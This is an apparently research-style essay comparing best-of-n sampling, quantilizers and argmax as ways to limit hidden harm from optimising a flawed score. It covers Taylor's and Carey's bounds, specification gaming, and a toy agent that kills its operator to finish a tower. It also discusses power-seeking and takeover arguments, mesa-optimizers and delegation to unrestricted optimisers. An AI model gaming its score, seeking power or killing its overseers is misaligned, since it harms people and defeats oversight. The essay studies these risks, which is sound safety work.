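Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often majority voting rejects a correct answer. They gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open reasoning models and took a majority vote over 16 samples. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. In 43% of the cases where it was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples, so a better selection rule could have found it. In the other 57%, no sample was correct, so no selection rule could have helped.

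Ma and Zhang then looked for new evidence against the vote. The same model wrote eight programs to solve the problem, and the system changed its answer if at least six of them agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. With a threshold of five programs, it corrected 2.8 and introduced 0.7. Eight more attempts at ordinary reasoning rarely changed the answer. Running code may have supplied evidence that further reasoning did not, but Ma and Zhang did not isolate execution as the cause. The changes also affected few questions.

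## Whether sampling differs in kind or in degree from argmax

Best-of-n is itself an argmax, but only over n outputs sampled from a model. Given only the same 16 drafts about the carpet and the same reward model, an ideal maximiser would pick the same draft. Any difference in safety between the two must therefore come from the options and not from the rule of choice.

The strongest reason to say that sampling differs in kind from argmax is that it has a guarantee, from work on quantilizers, that argmax lacks.

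### Quantilizers and their bound

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by score. Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the rule as an alternative to maximising expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and ignores the possibility of causing a crash. A quantilizer's base distribution could be a model of the plans human traders would choose.

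Suppose that one in a million human plans would crash the market, and that these plans would also make the most money. A maximiser always picks one of them. A 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the top 1% of plans, so it picks one that crashes the market once in 10,000 times.

The general bound follows from the amplification cap. Let D(a) be the base probability of plan a. The quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the distribution and scales it up by 1/q, so it chooses plan a with probability at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm from plan a that the score leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Expected harm is then at most

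Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · (expected harm under the base distribution).

A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much expected harm as imitating the traders, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. Nobody has to know which plans are harmful, as long as the base distribution does little harm on average.

Taylor also proved that, if we know only that the average harm under the base distribution D is k, a quantilizer has the highest average score of any selection rule that guarantees expected harm of at most k/q. Suppose a rule multiplies the probability of plan a the most, by a factor t. If that plan causes all the harm, its harm is k/D(a), and the rule's expected harm is t·k. The guarantee therefore requires that the rule multiply no plan's probability by more than 1/q. Under that limit, the average score is highest when the top-scoring plans get as much probability as the limit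 allows and the others get none, which is how a quantilizer assigns probability.

An unrestricted argmax has no such bound, because it can choose a plan that the base distribution never produces. That plan's harm does not count towards k and could be any size. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states as a theorem that if a rule might choose something outside the support of the base distribution, its results could be arbitrarily bad.

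### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n, like a quantilizer with q = 1/n, makes any output at most n times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most n times that of the base distribution. It selects slightly less strongly than the quantilizer, with a KL divergence up to one nat lower. At n = 100, the winner's average percentile rank is 99.0, compared with 99.5 for the quantilizer.

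The quantilizer therefore achieves a slightly higher score for the same worst case. Suppose scores range evenly from 0 to 1 and overestimate the true reward by 0.001 on average. A quantilizer's true reward is then at least 1 − q/2 − 0.001/q. The best guarantee is 0.955 for the quantilizer, at q = 4.5%, and 0.938 for best-of-n, at n = 31. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, calls best-of-n a simpler method that is almost as good.

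### When the guarantee fails

Taylor's bound assumes that the score leaves out harms but not benefits. Carey considers what happens if it also leaves out benefits of unlimited size, while the hidden harm of any one plan is at most c. The base distribution can then look harmless on average because a few plans have very large hidden benefits. If the quantilizer discards those plans, every plan it keeps could do the full harm c. Maximising the score has the same worst-case harm and a higher score, so it has the better guarantee. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. A limit on the average harm, without subtracting the benefits, would restore the bound.

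Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward, so an agent trained to maximise the score fell over. Quantilizers beat the score-maximising agent on true reward in all three tasks. Only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in the hopping task, did substantially better than imitating all the human demonstrations. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on the top-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule in the theorems.

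A developer also has to find a base distribution to trust. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a 2022 post by Adam Jermyn, suggests training a language model on human text and asking it what a good person would do. Jermyn notes that the model might instead imitate someone who only believes they are good. A commenter adds that the guarantee disappears if an action can do unlimited harm. Strictly, only the average harm has to be finite, but a developer can learn almost nothing about enormous, extremely rare harms from a sample of ordinary plans.

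### What happens as n grows

As n grows without limit, best-of-n approaches an argmax over every output the model can sample, as a quantilizer does when q shrinks to zero. A language model that samples without truncation can produce any string, so the argmax is over all strings, including gibberish.

Best-of-n sampling differs in kind from argmax in that, for every finite n, its expected harm is guaranteed to be at most n times the base distribution's. Argmax has no such guarantee. But no particular n separates the two. The guarantee weakens in proportion to n, and it is worthless once that limit is more than anyone would accept.

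Jermyn argues that sampling differs from argmax in degree, mainly because the selection that makes a quantilizer more capable also makes it more dangerous. Suppose one plan in a billion is disastrous but outscores all the others. The table shows the number of samples, n, that gives an even chance of drawing at least one successful plan, and the probability that best-of-n returns the disastrous plan at that n.

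| Share of plans that succeed | Samples for an even chance | Chance of returning the disastrous plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 1 in 140 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | 1 in 1,400 |

The risk depends on how common disastrous plans are compared with successful ones. The cap gives strong protection on an ordinary task but very little when success is almost as rare as disaster.

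Jermyn also expects the rarest samples to be more dangerous in themselves. A model asked for an exceptional biologist's plan might rarely produce the plan of a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Selection also takes a lot of compute. Choosing from the top 1/1,024 of a distribution amounts to 10 bits of optimisation and takes about a thousand samples, while 20 bits takes about a million. Jermyn doubts that selection can compete with training a larger model for longer.

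### Linked decisions

The bound covers only a single choice. Suppose a quantilizer trades stocks by picking from the top 10% of human actions each day, and the market crashes only if it dumps the same stock on five consecutive days. If human traders would dump the stock on 1% of days, independently, the chance that they dump it on all five is one in 10 billion. The quantilizer can raise the daily chance tenfold, to 10%, which raises the chance of all five 100,000-fold, to one in 100,000.

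This happens only if the harm depends on a combination of choices. If each day's harm did not depend on earlier choices, the total expected harm would still be at most 10 times the base distribution's. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A reply to Alex Altair's *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) similarly argues that a hundred actions in a row at the 99th percentile do not add up to a policy at the 99th percentile.

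A system can keep the original bound by ranking complete five-day plans and choosing only once, but it gets much less selection for the same compute. With step-by-step selection, ten steps of 20 candidates each have a combined cap of 20^10, about the same as best-of-n with n = 10 trillion. Nothing in the theory makes a cap that large safe. It would allow a kind of plan that the base model writes once in 10 trillion attempts to become almost certain.

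### Harmful plans that the base distribution already contains

Thomas Kwa's *The murderous shortcut* (2024) observes that a quantilizer is unsafe if most of the plans that achieve the goal are unsafe. It then uses a toy model to show how this could happen even if harmful actions are extremely rare.

An agent has to place N bricks in a row to build a tower near a clumsy human operator. At each step it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, or does nothing. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it kills the operator and places a normal brick. While alive, the operator will knock over any tower that contains a wobbly brick, so the agent has to place only normal bricks. Once the operator is dead, it can use either kind.

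Killing the operator therefore doubles the chance of success at every later step. Among plans that succeed, the odds that the operator is killed are 4 · 10⁻²⁰ · (2^N − 1) to 1. The operator dies in about 4% of successful plans for a tower of 60 bricks, 60% for 65 bricks, and 99.9% for 75 bricks. If the operator doesn't mind wobbly bricks, killing brings no lasting advantage and stays unlikely until N is around 10²⁰.

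Plain best-of-n could not come close to this danger, because only about one random plan in 10^42 completes a 75-brick tower. A billion samples would probably include a complete tower of 15 bricks, but at that height the odds of a killing are about one in 760 trillion. The high probabilities of a killing apply to an agent that reliably succeeds at long tasks. Kwa models training as keeping only the plans that succeed. Search that selects at every step could have a similar effect. The example also depends on killing being useful at every later step. Kwa expects this to be true of real actions that increase an agent's power, such as copying itself onto a thousand servers.

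### How much selection useful tasks need

A commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers only have to be safer than optimisers that do not sample from a generative model, and that quantilizers suit tasks that need little filtering. In the table above, if one plan in ten accomplishes a task, seven samples are enough for an even chance of finding such a plan. The commenter also considered an unsafe training distribution a bigger problem than the loss of safety from filtering.

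A better base model also reduces the selection needed. Suppose an improved model raises the share of successful plans from one in 100,000 to one in 10. The n needed for a 90% chance of at least one success falls from about 230,000 to 22. The bound on harm falls by a factor of about 10,000 if the new model's plans are no more harmful on average.

That condition may not hold, because plans from a more capable model can have larger effects. In Jermyn's example, a model imitating a brilliant biologist invents something valuable that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. If the new model's plans were 100 times as harmful on average, the bound would still be about 100 times lower than before. But if the improvement came from training on high-scoring plans, the developer would have to check the new base distribution again.

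### Cutting off the top scores

If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, a system could avoid them. Altair asks why a quantilizer should not sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the action at the 99th.

When nobody knows which actions are harmful, excluding the highest-scoring ones slightly weakens the guarantee. A 0.1-quantilizer caps expected harm at 10 times that of the base distribution. Sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles uses only 9% of the distribution, so the cap rises to 11.1 times while the average score falls. Always taking the action at the 99th percentile is worse, since all the harm could lie in that one action. Randomness helps because a predictable rule may consistently pick actions whose scores are wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that picks at random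 among all states with a high observed reward. It loses little when few states have a false reward, but they note that randomising would achieve nothing if the false rewards fell on random states.

A cut-off helps if the developer knows that the top-ranked outputs are bad. In the earlier example, where quality equals rank except that the top 5% of outputs are worthless, sampling between the 90th and 95th percentiles gives an average quality of 0.925, while the best of the five selection rules compared earlier reached 0.69. One reply to Altair adds that someone who knew the exact distributions of true reward and error could calculate the best percentile and always choose it, but that small mistakes about those distributions can change the answer greatly.

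Taking the second-best of n samples is a simple version of the idea. At n = 100, its cap is about 37 instead of 100, and the average percentile rank falls only from 99 to 98. If one output in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores everything else, best-of-100 returns an exploit 9.5% of the time. The second-best rule returns one only if the batch contains at least two, which happens 0.5% of the time. This advantage mostly disappears when exploits are common. If 5% of outputs are exploits, the second-best rule returns one 96% of the time.

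Another reply to Altair is that a cut-off is acceptable for everyday tasks such as stacking blocks, but not for curing cancer. A cure would be an unlikely result under any distribution of human actions, so a rule that allows only likely actions would exclude it too.

### Arguments for catastrophe that assume maximisation

One common argument for catastrophic risk from AI starts with a capable system whose goal leaves out something that people value. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so the plan that scores highest involves taking control from people, and the system carries it out.

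The final step of the argument fails for a sampler with a modest n and a safe base distribution. The highest-scoring plan may well be catastrophic, but the sampler is unlikely ever to generate it. If catastrophic plans make up one in 10^12 of the base model's outputs, best-of-1,000 returns one at most once in a billion requests. This reply does not rebut the claim about power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim has some truth but may have limited predictive value.

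Some arguments that agents tend to seek power do not require maximisation. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use the example of Pac-Man, in which the player can die at once or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. If three different values are assigned to these outcomes in all six possible orders, death is best in two and a fruit is best in four, so staying alive, which keeps more options open, is best under most goals. The same tendency appears in many other decision rules, including random choice. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes quantilizers and the best of k random draws among these rules.

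For best-of-k, however, the thesis assumes that every option is equally likely to be drawn. Suppose the base distribution instead gives death a probability of 98% and each fruit 1%. Best-of-2 then reaches a fruit at most 4% of the time, whatever the goal. More generally, if power-seeking plans have a base probability of b, best-of-n chooses one with probability at most n·b. Counting the goals that favour power therefore predicts little about a sampler whose base distribution rarely produces power-seeking plans.

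The argument becomes strong again if training changes the sampler, because training on selected outputs raises b itself, and a low cap on the final selection does not reverse that increase. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful reinforcement learning will be easier to direct towards a wide range of outcomes, and so will produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

It also regains its force if the model does its own searching before it writes an answer. *Embedded Agency* uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a system that was produced by a search and itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from its designers' objective. Each sample from such a model is already the result of optimisation. A plan that looks extreme to people could be the model's usual answer, and best-of-n would then return it even at n = 1.

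A sampled plan can also hand the task to an unrestricted optimiser, for instance by including a program that searches for the highest score. The cap limits how often selection returns such a plan, but not what the program does when it runs. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* counters that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the same rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. The cap supports MIRI's argument only where delegation is rare in the base distribution, and it may be common for a model that often writes optimisation code.
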